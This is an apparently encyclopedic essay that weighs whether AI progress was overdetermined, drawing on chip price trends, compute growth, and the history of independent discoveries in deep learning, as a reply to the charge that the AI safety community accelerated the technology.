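# Overdetermined AI progress as a defense against blame for accelerating it

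## The accusation and the defense

The overdetermination defense is a reply to the charge that people who feared a catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI) helped bring it closer. The charge is aimed at the safety community, made up of researchers, funders and writers who organized around catastrophic risk from AI. Many of them belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with money and careers, or to the rationalists, who gathered around the online forum LessWrong. Critics, including several members of the community, say it helped to start, fund and staff the companies that now build the most capable AI, and supplied some of the methods. Defenders answer that rapid progress would have come anyway, because cheaper chips, rich technology companies, academic research and rivalry between states were all driving it.

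Both sides are arguing about what would have happened if certain people had acted differently. Nobody can observe that, so both sides rely on indirect evidence about who else was working on the same thing, how far behind they were, and why they were doing it.

### The technology in brief

Modern AI rests on neural networks, which are programs containing a very large number of adjustable numbers. Engineers train a neural network rather than write rules for it. Training adjusts the numbers example by example until the program's outputs are close to the ones the engineers want. This takes an enormous amount of simple arithmetic. Graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first designed to draw video-game images, suit the job because they carry out thousands of small calculations at once. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations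 (FLOP).

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text, and by doing this repeatedly it can write answers, essays or computer code. Language models tend to improve when engineers train larger ones on more data with more compute, which researchers call scaling. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is further training in which people judge a model's answers and engineers adjust the model toward the answers people preferred. RLHF turned raw language models into usable assistants such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. OpenAI, Google's DeepMind, and Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started, all set out to build AGI. All three are frontier laboratories, meaning they train models at or near the most capable level of their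 time.

### The accusation

The best-known statement of the charge is *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023), a set of messages by Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace of Lightcone, the organization that runs LessWrong. Lightcone had opened an office in Berkeley in August 2021 for people working on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster. In January 2023 the two men explained on the office's internal chat why they wanted to close it, and they later published the messages. They wrote that ideas about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend) and the two movements around them "played a pretty substantial role in the founding of the three leading AGI labs". The message also claims a "quite large counterfactual effect on AI timelines", meaning how soon AGI arrives. Its writer said he would have felt better about a world without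 any of the three labs, though he was quite uncertain.

The messages also covered research methods. In a passage reproduced on the forum page *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*, the writer guessed that RLHF research had been "pushing on a commercialization bottleneck" and had caused a huge uptick in AI investment, and perhaps an arms race involving Microsoft. Safety-minded researchers had worked on RLHF to make AI do what people want, which also makes it something people will pay for.

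A commenter on the post described the causal story in four steps. Concern about alignment gave some important companies an early start. These companies aimed explicitly at general AI, whereas ordinary firms would have solved narrow tasks for incremental profit. Their ambition made it respectable to spend millions of dollars on training a general model, which investors might otherwise have dismissed as science fiction. The spending then brought forward both better algorithms and the demand for better hardware. This story could hold even if the safety community did not do most of the research. A later argument from the same circles was that safety people did a small share of all work on AI capabilities, but a much larger share of the work by people who took AGI seriously, at a time when few did.

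It is unclear how much weight to give the 2023 statement. It began as a chat message, and a member of the team explained in the comments that he and his colleagues were still working through their views and had not meant to set a narrative. Its historical claims are also better supported for some laboratories than for others. One commenter immediately accepted the claim about Anthropic but wanted more detail on OpenAI, since the fact that key people talked at conferences falls far short of showing that OpenAI would not exist without those conferences.

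A commenter repeated the charge more briefly in 2026, in response to *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. That post, by an employee of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, urged people to found organizations that train and recruit newcomers to the field. The commenter answered that earlier work of this kind, loosely defined, had given rise to all three leading laboratories, and that anyone who counts them should conclude that such work "has probably been strongly net negative to date". The commenter left open whether to count them.

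The reply to that comment mixed two answers. The first was that whoever blames the community for the laboratories must also credit it with the whole movement that now works on catastrophic risk. The second was that the acceleration had been too small for avoiding it to have gained the world much useful time. Someone who gives the first answer accepts that the community made a difference but disputes that the harm outweighed the good. The second answer is the overdetermination defense proper, and it needs a different kind of evidence, namely facts about everyone else.

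Some people make the accusation without that evidence. A former climate activist, commenting under *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post*, wrote that the safety community "has created the AGI race", prefacing the claim with "Counterfactuals and uncertainties aside". The two sides disagree only about the counterfactual, so setting it aside leaves little to dispute. The commenter's observation about the money that ChatGPT attracted is more useful, because it bears on how independent the other causes were.

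### The defense as an argument

Defenders usually make their case in a sentence or two. A version strong enough to defeat the charge, if all its steps hold, looks like this:

1. Chips: the price of computation was falling steadily, because gamers, businesses and scientists wanted better processors for reasons of their own.
2. Company money: Google, Microsoft, Meta and other firms could afford to train very large models and stood to profit from them.
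3. Academic research: scientists with no tie to the safety community were already developing neural networks, and would have found the main methods themselves.
4. State rivalry: governments, above all those of the United States and China, saw AI as a source of economic and military power and would have pushed for it.
5. Each of these causes was enough to produce AI as capable as today's at about the time it in fact arrived, whatever the safety community did.
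6. The safety community therefore did not bring dangerous AI forward by any amount that matters.
7. Nobody deserves blame for hastening an event that they did not hasten.
8. The safety community therefore deserves no blame for accelerating AI.

Step 5 carries the weight. A critic can grant that all four pressures existed and still deny that any of them would have delivered the same AI on the same schedule. A softer version of the step would have the causes suffice only in combination, which is easier to believe. It is also more fragile, because the argument then fails if a single one of the four turns out to have been weak, late or itself a product of the laboratories under accusation. (Step 7 looks like a truism, but "it would have happened anyway" is a plea with a long and contested history in law and moral philosophy.)

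Writers outside the safety community have published the fullest case for inevitability. In *The future of AI is already written*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) defend the work of their own company, Mechanize, which aims to automate all human jobs. They argue that physical constraints and economic incentives have already determined, at least "to a first approximation", which technologies people will invent and in what order, whatever anyone chooses now. Part of their evidence is simultaneous invention. For example, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on February 14, 1876. They also cite societies that independently developed writing, cities and bureaucracies.

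Barnett and his co-authors anticipate the objection that governments have held technologies back. They answer that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, oil and gas could replace it, whereas states kept building nuclear weapons, which had no substitute, despite efforts to limit their spread. They argue that AI able to do any job would be like nuclear weapons, since a country that refused it would soon fall behind.

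Even so, their thesis is weaker than step 5. Barnett and colleagues write that "delaying or regulating" such a technology may be possible, but forgoing it is not. They also say the only real choice is whether to hasten the revolution or wait for others to start it, which presupposes that its date can move. This is not a problem for them, because they think full automation is desirable and want it sooner. A member of the safety community who borrows their argument as an excuse can't justify acceleration that way.

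Luke Drago, co-founder of the company Workshop Labs, replied to them in *Technocalvinism*, a title that refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God has decided in advance who will go to hell. He thinks people call progress inevitable to escape blame for what they choose to speed up. He also lists three decisions that he considers far from inevitable. Google published its paper on the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, although keeping it secret would have been more profitable. Donors who expected no return promised a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a nonprofit. OpenAI later released ChatGPT although, by his account, most people inside the company did not expect it to succeed.

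Drago concludes that AGI is now decades closer, citing expert forecasts of the time until its arrival, which he says have shrunk tenfold since 2020. But the forecasts could have shrunk because progress sped up or because forecasters initially overestimated how long AGI would take, and the tenfold figure doesn't distinguish between these explanations. His examples also show more about AI in general than about the safety community. The community wasn't responsible for Google's decision to publish, and many people with many motives were involved in donating to OpenAI and releasing ChatGPT. The accusation requires showing both that progress depended on particular choices and that the safety community made those choices.

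### Overdetermination and preemption

In ordinary speech, "it would have happened anyway" covers two situations that philosophers separate. One is overdetermination, in which an outcome has two or more causes, each enough to produce it on its own. Suppose a family stays home from a picnic both because it is pouring with rain and because their car won't start. If the car had worked, they would still have stayed home because of the rain.

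In preemption, one cause produces the outcome before a backup can act. For example, a tenant notices a leak under her sink at nine in the morning and calls a plumber. If she hadn't, the man downstairs would have seen his ceiling dripping at noon and called one. A plumber would still have come, but three hours later and to a wetter floor, and it might have been a different plumber.

The history of AI looks much more like the leak than the picnic, because one group moved first at each stage while others were behind it, some of them close. DeepMind and OpenAI set out to build general AI when most companies and universities had no such plan. Google had invented the transformer and had its own language models, but OpenAI released a chatbot to the public first, and Google released its own within months. This pattern supports the claim that AI would have come without the first mover. It does not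 show that the first mover made no difference, because if the next group would have acted later, the first mover accelerated AI by the length of that delay.

Inventions vary greatly in how long they would have been delayed without their inventors. Barnett and colleagues report that Hans von Ohain ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937 and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April, so without von Ohain the jet engine would have arrived about a month later. But Drago points out that Greeks built a small analog computer for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and that nothing of similar complexity reappeared before the fourteenth century AD at the earliest. The Aztecs put wheels on toys but never built carts. Drago's cases are good evidence that a society can have everything it needs for an invention and still not make or use it. They are weaker evidence about how long a gap would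 last among wealthy companies that read one another's papers. The jet engine is closer to the AI case in that way, but one example can't settle the question.

The comparison with the leak also fails in a way that favors the accusers. The man downstairs would have called a plumber whether or not the tenant existed, but some companies and governments moved because a first mover had shown them that it was worth doing. The comment that blamed the safety community for the AGI race said that ChatGPT had drawn billions into AI from people who would otherwise never have looked at it. It added that a Peking University professor, Zhu Song-Chun, had just urged a Communist Party conference to go all in to beat the United States to AGI. If ChatGPT prompted such calls, it caused some of the rivalry that defenders say would have driven AI progress without it.

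The same dependence matters for future decisions. *A Frontier AI Company Should Shut Down* disputes the claim that stopping is pointless "because someone else will just build it instead". It argues that policymakers would notice if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed itself down and declared its own product a threat to human life. Other companies' behavior depends partly on what the first company does, so nobody can assume they would act the same way if it were gone.

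### Whether, when and how

"It would have happened anyway" can stand for any of three claims about advanced AI:

- Whether: it would have come at some point.
- When: it would have come at about the same date.
- How: it would have come in the same manner and in the same hands, with the same companies in front, as much secrecy or openness, and as much attention to safety.

Accelerating AI means bringing a given level of capability forward in time. Showing that advanced AI was inevitable does not answer the charge of accelerating it, because that does not establish how much later it would otherwise have come. A few years could matter a great deal to people who think society needs time to prepare.

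Most of the evidence for inevitability concerns whether AI advances would have happened anyway, but Barnett and colleagues offer some evidence about when. From Nvidia's revenue, they infer that the compute for a model at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, first became available around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. The short gap suggests that invention quickly follows opportunity, but it measures only how long one of the accused laboratories took. The defense depends on how long the next developer in line would have taken.

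Habryka drew the same line between whether and when. Readers of the 2023 post pressed him on how many years had been lost, suggesting anything from months to more than a decade. He replied that he did not think AGI happening soon was "particularly overdetermined", and that the outcome could differ quite a bit depending on details. He also thought it very unlikely that people around the rationalist movement had sped things up by more than a decade. According to another comment in the same exchange, chips would have become cheap enough for someone to try today's methods within ten years unless hardware progress stopped. Both comments could be right, since AI like today's could have been nearly certain to arrive within a decade while its date inside that decade stayed open, which leaves room for an acceleration of several years.

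Effects on how AI is developed can support either the accusation or the defense. In 2026 a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum thought the best criticism of early safety work was that it had made the race among laboratories start earlier, go faster and "be more intense", but admitted to not having examined the history. The first two effects concern when AI arrives, while a more intense race could be more reckless without ending any sooner. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* imagines a history in which nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction and the public discovers language models in a "productivity spring" of 2025, more than two years after the real release of ChatGPT. The story accepts that the laboratories accelerated progress, but criticizes people who argue about counterfactuals for assuming that AI companies would have cared about safety anyway. It is fiction and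 so isn't evidence for either claim, but it shows how the same people could have both moved the date forward and changed what the companies worried about.

In *EA, AI, and the rationality community*, a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen quotes Habryka and Pace and agrees with them about the community's influence, which he calls remarkable but regrets much less than they do. In his view, interest in funding safety cannot be separated from AI progress, and the "Doomsters" are "de facto the greatest accelerationists". Part of his argument is that the more people talk about doom, the more the subject falls to the national security establishment, which already handles existential and foreign threats. That would change who controls AI, even if the timeline stayed the same.

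### Three questions for each cause

Chips, company money, academic research and state rivalry have different histories, so the defense may hold for some and not others. Three questions bring out the differences.

1. Was the cause strong enough alone? Overdetermination in the strict sense requires that each cause could have produced the outcome without the others. Cheap chips train nothing until somebody buys them for the purpose, and a company with billions to spend still needs a method that works. Where two causes needed each other, a defender has one joint cause to offer and cannot count it twice.

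2. Did it exist independently of the accused? Anything that the safety community or its laboratories set in motion cannot serve as a backup for them. Timing matters a good deal here. According to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), AI executives and researchers increasingly saw a race that they could not safely slow on their own, and were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint. That is fair evidence that each laboratory now has competitors close behind it. But OpenAI and Anthropic are each other's competitors, so part of the pressure in 2026 comes from the organizations whose founding is in dispute. It tells us little about who would have been racing in 2016.

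3. Does it fix the date? A cause can make an outcome certain and still leave years of slack. Falling prices set an earliest date, the point at which a large training run first becomes affordable to somebody. They do not determine when anyone will decide to pay for it, and the accusation is largely about who made that decision, and how early.

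## Cheaper and faster chips

The safety community contributed less to chips than to the other three causes in the defense, because video game players paid for much of the chips' early development. A game has to compute the colors of millions of pixels many times a second, and most of those pixels can be computed separately. GPU designers therefore put many small processors on one chip to work in parallel. An ordinary central processor (CPU) has a few powerful cores that can carry out almost any sequence of instructions, but it loses a lot of time fetching numbers from memory. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, which can be split up as easily as drawing a picture.

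Programmers found graphics chips awkward to use for anything but graphics until 2007, when Nvidia, the leading maker of the chips, released CUDA, software that lets people write general programs for its cards without having to express their calculations as graphics operations. In *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009) used CUDA to train deep belief networks, which are neural networks with several layers that find patterns in unlabeled data. They compared a GeForce GTX 280, a gaming card with 240 small cores, with a dual-core CPU running the fastest mathematical software they could find for it. The card was 13 times faster on the smallest network. On the largest, which had 45 million adjustable numbers, it was 73 times faster and processed a million training examples in 29 minutes, while the CPU needed more than a day. The earlier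 networks they surveyed had between 1.6 and 3.8 million adjustable numbers.

The three researchers had to adapt their programs to the card to get this speed. When they multiplied two 1000-by-1000 grids, the arithmetic took only half a percent of the total time, and the rest went on moving numbers between the computer's memory and the card's. They got around this by keeping the whole network on the card and sending the examples across in large batches. For another method, sparse coding, the speedup over the CPU was only 5 to 15 times, even after they redesigned the algorithm to suit the card.

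The safety community had no part in any of this. The US military's research agency DARPA and the Office of Naval Research funded the Stanford work. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) cites earlier attempts by other groups, from 2004 onward, to run neural networks on graphics chips. LessWrong opened in 2009, and DeepMind, the oldest of the three accused laboratories, was founded in 2010. By then, Nvidia and its gaming customers had already made parallel chips cheap, and a few university groups had run neural networks on them.

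### How much of the growth came from better chips

Price-performance is the computation a dollar buys on a given chip. *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the nonprofit research institute Epoch AI updated in November 2026, estimates that the price-performance of AI chips has grown 1.49x a year since 2023, after inflation (90% confidence interval 1.36x to 1.66x). It rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. These figures use the peak speeds on the chips' specification sheets and one representative price for most chips, so a real buyer's gain could differ a good deal.

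Training compute has grown much faster. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about 5x a year since 2020, with a range of 4x to 6x. Suppose that compute grows 5x a year and price-performance 1.4x, a round figure near the bottom of the published interval. Spending must then grow by 5 ÷ 1.4, or about 3.6x a year. Because growth rates multiply, the way to divide the total between them is to take logarithms, which turn the multiplication into a sum:

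ln 5 = ln 1.4 + ln 3.6

1.61 ≈ 0.34 + 1.27

Cheaper chips account for 0.34 of the 1.61, or about a fifth, and higher spending accounts for the rest. Using 1.49x instead of 1.4x raises the chips' share to a quarter, and even at the top of Epoch AI's interval it is just under a third. The dashboard's own estimate that training costs are rising 3.5x a year gives nearly the same split.

Epoch AI has also broken down the growth in training compute by physical quantity, using the ten largest models of each period since 2018. Compute grew 4.2x a year over that time.

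| Where the growth came from | Growth per year | Share of the total, by logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| More chips in each run | 1.69x | about 40% |
| Longer runs | 1.53x | about 33% |
| Faster chips | 1.41x | about 27% |

The three rates multiply to only 3.6x. Epoch AI attributes the shortfall to missing data, since it does not have all three quantities for every model. For the models where it does, the rates multiply to 4.3x. Faster chips account for a larger share here than cheaper chips did above, partly because the years differ and partly because faster chips usually cost more. Nvidia's GB300, for example, costs about 5.5 times what the P100 cost at its launch in 2016, but it is about 200 times as powerful, so a dollar buys 37 times as much computing power.

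Longer runs are a form of spending too, because a company that ties up its chips for an extra month pays for that month or gives up whatever else the chips could have done. Runs can't keep getting longer at this rate. Epoch AI thinks it makes little economic sense to train for more than about nine months, and it expects frontier models to reach that limit around 2027. After that, developers would have to add chips faster to keep the trend going.

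So somewhere between two-thirds and four-fifths of the growth in training compute comes from decisions to buy or use more hardware. This accounting probably understates the effect of the chips, because falling prices can cause some of the spending. A company that would never have paid several billion dollars for an experiment might pay $100 million for it once chips are cheaper.

### What falling prices do establish

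If computation per dollar grows 1.4x a year, the same computation costs 5.4 times less after five years. A training run that costs $100 million today would then cost about $19 million, and after ten years about $3.5 million. A run that only a few of the richest companies would consider soon becomes affordable for mid-sized companies and government agencies, and eventually for some universities. This is good evidence that AI like today's would have come eventually, since preventing it would require every organization that could afford such a run to decline every year, even as their number grew. Epoch AI projects that by 2030 developers will have trained tens to hundreds of models with more than 10^26 FLOP each, several times its estimate for GPT-4.

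Falling chip prices are much weaker evidence about when AI progress would have happened. If compute per dollar grows 1.4x a year, it takes nearly five years for a fixed budget to buy the fivefold increase in compute that developers achieved each year. A developer who can now afford last year's largest run is also behind the frontier. The computing performance of the leading AI supercomputers doubled every nine months, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), and those in private industry pulled away from those in government and academia. Falling prices let more actors repeat what the leaders had done, but didn't let them keep up.

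### When the compute for GPT-4 first existed

Barnett and colleagues do not show how they got from Nvidia's revenue to a date of 2020 for GPT-4-level compute, but a rough version of the calculation is possible. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2×10^25 FLOP. Two of the three Mechanize authors commented on a draft of that analysis, so they would presumably accept the number. Suppose a developer had run A100s, which Nvidia launched in 2020, for 90 days at a third of their rated speed. It would have needed around 25,000 chips, which would have cost about $320 million in 2025 dollars at the A100's price-performance in Epoch AI's data. That is roughly a twentieth of the $6.7 billion or so in data-center revenue that Nvidia reported for the fiscal year that ended in January 2021.

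The inference therefore looks about right, but "available" is a matter of degree. Given a year, the developer could have managed with about $80 million of chips. A buyer willing to pay several times more could have started earlier with older chips. The 2020 date depends on assumptions about how much of Nvidia's output one organization would buy and how long it would wait, which are what the accusation is about.

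No one came close to using that much compute in 2020 either. GPT-3, the largest language model of that year, took 3.1×10^23 FLOP in Epoch AI's table of models, about a sixty-fifth of GPT-4's total. Google's PaLM, published in April 2022, took 2.5×10^24, an eighth of GPT-4's total. Earlier, there may have been a longer period when chips were available but few people used them. Epoch AI suggests that between 2010 and 2018 researchers ran experiments that were small for the hardware they could have had, and that growth in training compute slowed once runs passed about 10^22 FLOP and needed large dedicated clusters. Epoch AI is not confident in this explanation. If it is correct, it counts against the claim by Barnett and colleagues that invention follows quickly once the prerequisites are in place, since the chips were available for years before researchers made full use of them.

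A starting date of 2020 limits how early GPT-4 could have come, since no amount of enthusiasm would have produced it in 2012. But it doesn't set a maximum on the acceleration, because it doesn't limit how long the next developer would have taken after OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

The maximum delay can be estimated from falling prices and a guess about what other developers would have spent. An extreme guess is that after 2020 nobody would ever have spent more on a training run than OpenAI spent on GPT-3. If the computation a dollar buys grows 1.4x a year, that budget would buy 65 times as much after a little over 12 years. It would therefore cover GPT-4's compute in 2032, ten years after OpenAI used it. At 1.49x a year, the date is 2030. This roughly fits Habryka's opinion that an acceleration of more than a decade was very unlikely. If budgets had instead stopped growing at PaLM's level,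 the same arithmetic gives a delay of five or six years from 2022.

When the accused laboratories trained these models, budgets were rising and researchers were finding ways to get more from the same compute. Either trend would shorten the delay, perhaps by a lot, so the figures are better read as upper limits than as estimates. The figures also depend on the assumption that chips would have improved just as fast without an AI boom, which is less certain for recent years than for earlier ones.

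### How independent the chips were

Nvidia took a long-term risk on CUDA, building support for it into ordinary gaming cards years before neural networks brought in much money. Hooker explains that chip companies seldom took such risks because a new generation of chip typically cost $30 million to $80 million and took two or three years to develop, and because for decades general-purpose processors improved so quickly that they soon caught up with anything specialized. Engineers did build machines for neural networks in the late 1980s and the 1990s, but the machines weren't profitable without a consumer market. If Nvidia had dropped CUDA, researchers might have had to wait for another company's tools, and nobody knows how long. AI progress therefore depended more on particular decisions than a smooth price curve suggests, but this decision was Nvidia's, so it doesn't support blaming the safety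 community.

Hooker argues more broadly that research ideas often win a "hardware lottery", succeeding because they suit the available hardware and software rather than because they are better than the alternatives. Neural networks lost out for a long time. Researchers invented backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust a network's numbers, in 1963, and others reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had most of the other parts too, but the field did not widely accept deep neural networks until about three decades after the main pieces were in place. Hooker attributes the delay largely to CPUs, and calls the arrival of suitable chips a "hardware fluke". She compares a Google team that used 16,000 CPU cores in 2012 to train a network that recognized cats with another team that did the same task a year later using two CPU cores and four GPUs.

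This history partly supports the defense. It suggests that researchers with the right ideas could do little without the chips, and that academics soon used the chips once gamers had paid for them. But it weakens the stronger claim that AI's schedule was fixed. If video games had needed a different kind of processor, neural networks might have succeeded later, and no one could have detected the delay from the steady fall in chip prices. Hooker concedes that it is hard to model whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

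The lottery also affects what kind of AI people build. Hooker's example is capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images, which run reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and on TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that in generative AI, chips optimized for transformers could similarly lead the field to neglect designs that would be better in the long run. AI research can also influence which chips get made. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to write algorithms for chips that do not yet exist, to create a market for those chips. Once people design chips for AI, better chips are partly a result of interest in AI, not purely an outside cause of it.

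This had begun well before ChatGPT. Google was already using its own TPUs in the 2010s, for business reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. Rahman estimates in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* that chip speed grows 36% a year, and credits part of that growth to designs specialized for AI. Still, the price trend does not seem to depend heavily on AI demand. An older estimate that Epoch AI quotes has the price-performance of CPUs doubling every 2.3 years, or about 1.35x a year, not far below the recent rate for AI chips. A defender could use the lower figure without weakening the argument much, since a fixed budget would take 2.3 years to double its computation instead of 2.1. The comparison isn't decisive, because by Hooker's account the easy gains from shrinking transistors were ending, and without AI customers chipmakers might have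 had less reason to find other gains.

Epoch AI reports that the computing power of newly sold AI chips grew about 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and about 2.5x a year since 2024. In its data, spending on AI chips rose from $3.8 billion in the first quarter of 2023 to $15.5 billion in the last quarter of that year and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025, all in 2025 dollars. The boom may have had mixed effects on prices. It gave Nvidia the revenue and incentive to release much better chips, but it also let the company keep its margins high. By the end of 2025, Google's best chips delivered about two and a half times as much computation per dollar, at cost, as the average AI chip sold.

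OpenAI and Anthropic did not buy most of these chips. Epoch AI estimates that most AI compute probably goes to uses outside the frontier laboratories, although the two companies' shares are growing. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's compute spending rose from $433 million in all of 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. But other buyers were also responding to ChatGPT, so their orders are not clearly independent of the laboratories. Someone defending the founding of DeepMind in 2010 or OpenAI in 2015 against the charge that it brought AI forward can fairly point to a chip trend that gamers and ordinary computer users had sustained for decades. The chips of 2024 or 2026 don't support the same defense, since some of them would not exist if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT when it did.

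## Academic research and independent discovery

AI progress requires methods as well as chips, so the defense also depends on the methods having come from outside the safety community. This is easy to show for the years before 2015. It is harder to show how soon a second group would have found each method if the first had not, and the delay varies a good deal from one method to the next.

### From ImageNet to the transformer

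In the mid-2000s, most image-recognition researchers tested their programs on a few thousand images. Fei-Fei Li, then a young professor at Princeton, wanted millions of labeled images. By her own account, senior colleagues advised her against the project and her applications for federal grants failed. She first planned to pay undergraduates to label the images, which she estimated would take 90 years. Then a graduate student happened to mention Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and she hired workers there instead. Her team published ImageNet in 2009 with 3.2 million images in more than 5,000 categories. From 2010, its organizers ran a yearly contest in which programs sorted photographs into 1,000 categories.

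Few people expected neural networks to win it. Only small groups had kept working on them through the lean years, the best known led by Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, Yann LeCun in New York, Yoshua Bengio in Montreal and Jürgen Schmidhuber at the Swiss institute IDSIA. In February 2011 Dan Cireşan and four colleagues at IDSIA posted a paper on training image networks with gaming graphics cards, which they found 10 to 60 times faster than a CPU. That August their networks won a contest for recognizing German traffic signs, identifying 99.46% correctly, compared with 98.84% for human volunteers.

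In September 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered the ImageNet contest with AlexNet, a network of 60 million adjustable numbers trained for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards. The contest allowed a program five guesses per picture and counted an error only if all five were wrong. AlexNet's error rate was 15.3%, and the runner-up's was 26.2%. The winners of 2010 and 2011, which used hand-designed visual features, had error rates of 28.2% and 25.8%, so the older methods were improving slowly if at all.

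The Swiss group is the obvious candidate to have done the same thing if the Toronto group had not. It won two contests on biomedical images in 2012, and a similar network could plausibly have won ImageNet in 2013 or 2014. A substitute for ImageNet itself is harder to find. A group led from MIT had collected 80 million tiny pictures by 2008, but it took the labels from search engines and many were wrong. If Li had followed the advice, the Toronto network would have had no large contest to win, and nobody knows how long the field would have waited for one. This was real contingency, but it turned on Li and a handful of neural network researchers, none of whom was acting out of concern about AI catastrophe. (Sutskever co-founded OpenAI three years later, so in his case academic research supplied the accused laboratory.)

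Google researchers working on machine translation developed the transformer. Most translation programs of the time used recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word after another and so make poor use of a GPU. In 2014, researchers in Montreal had improved these networks by adding attention, which lets the program look back at the words of the original most relevant to the word it is about to write. The Google team kept attention and dropped the word-by-word reading. In June 2017 it reported a score of 28.4 for English to German on BLEU, which measures how closely a program's translations match human ones.

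Five weeks earlier, Facebook researchers had published a translation network that also did not use recurrence. Its structure came from image networks, and it scored 25.2 on the same test. Two large companies had evidently recognized the same limitation, and one of them would probably have overcome it without the other. But Facebook's design was not a transformer, and there is no good evidence that anyone else was about to publish one. Schmidhuber maintains that his 1991 design was closely related to the transformer. If so, the central idea had been in print for about 25 years with little effect.

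An alignment researcher who had worked on RLHF used this history to answer the charge that safety work drives AI capabilities. He pointed out that Google researchers doing ordinary language work introduced the transformer, and that Alec Radford introduced generative pre-training at OpenAI with no connection to alignment. Generative pre-training means first training a network to predict ordinary text and then adapting it to particular tasks. He was right that neither method came from alignment research, but this answers only part of the accusation, because Radford worked at a laboratory whose founding is itself part of the dispute.

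Other people were already close to pre-training, which helps the defense more. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder published a version in January 2018, and the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI published another in February. Both used recurrent networks. OpenAI published its version, which used a transformer, in June, and Google published BERT in October. However, the alignment researcher did not think that the existence of other people made an early contribution harmless. He wrote that doing things sooner matters a lot and is probably the main kind of effect anyone has in science and engineering.

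### What the gaps measure

The table below gives the dates when pairs of teams made similar results public. The first row covers the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to produce new examples resembling its training data.

| Result | Earlier team | Later team | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | University of Amsterdam, December 2013 | DeepMind, January 2014 | 4 weeks |
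| Translation without recurrence | Facebook, May 2017 | Google, June 2017 | 5 weeks |
| Translation with a pair of recurrent networks | Montreal, June 2014 | Google, September 2014 | 3 months |
| Language-model pre-training | Howard and Ruder, January 2018 | OpenAI, June 2018 | 5 months |
| Image networks trained on gaming cards | IDSIA, February 2011 | Toronto, September 2012 | 20 months |

As with the two jet engines, the gap between two teams' results is a fair estimate of the delay without the earlier team, provided that neither team knew of the other. Only the autoencoder meets that condition. The Toronto researchers cited the Swiss work, and Google's 2014 translation paper cited the one from Montreal. A later team that learned from the earlier one would have taken longer on its own, so the gap underestimates the delay. The gap can also overestimate it, because a team that reads that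 somebody has solved its problem usually moves on, and nobody records when it would have finished.

All the gaps in the table are under two years, which is good evidence for the defense as far as methods go. But I listed only pairs of discoveries, so a method that only one group ever thought of cannot appear.

### How often two people find the same thing

*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Most of the independent finds fell within the same decade, according to Writing for Your Life's *A collection of existing parts*. In 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton found 261 examples and observed that writers had been repeatedly rediscovering the idea of multiple discovery since the early nineteenth century. He held that independent discovery by several people is the normal pattern in science,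 and that discoveries made only once are the ones that need explaining.

Barnett and colleagues quote Merton's claim and base their case for inevitability on it. They describe technology as a tree that people discover rather than design, in which each technology depends on earlier ones, as the telescope depends on ground lenses. Their examples include the telephone, the jet engine, and the process still used to smelt aluminum, which Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France each found in 1886.

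In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton wrote that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators have turned their attention to the problem. Barnett and colleagues expect economic incentives to attract that attention. The critics charge that, for general AI, a good part of it came from the safety community when few others were interested. Merton's theory is therefore compatible with the accusation.

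Lists of twin discoveries also don't show how common twins are, because they leave out discoveries that only one person made. Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, looked for studies that counted all the discoveries in a field. Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academics in 1966 and found that 1.2% had already seen somebody else publish the result they were working on. If people are on average halfway through a project, that implies a risk of about 2.5% per project. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein measured the rate more directly in structural biology, where researchers who work out the shape of a protein deposit it confidentially in a common database before they publish. In 2.9% of cases, more than one team had been working on the same thing. Disputes at the US patent office suggest a far lower rate of simultaneous invention, around 0.02%.

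Clancy turns these rates into waiting times. If somebody else has a probability *p* of making a discovery in any given year, the chance that nobody has made it after *n* years is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If *p* is 2% to 3%, the chance that no one has rediscovered a discovery after 20 years is 54% to 67%. If *p* is 10%, it is 12%. The chance of rediscovery reaches 50% after about 27 years at 2.5% a year, and after six and a half years at 10%. For it to reach 50% in five months, the gap between the two pre-training papers, *p* would have to be about 80% a year.

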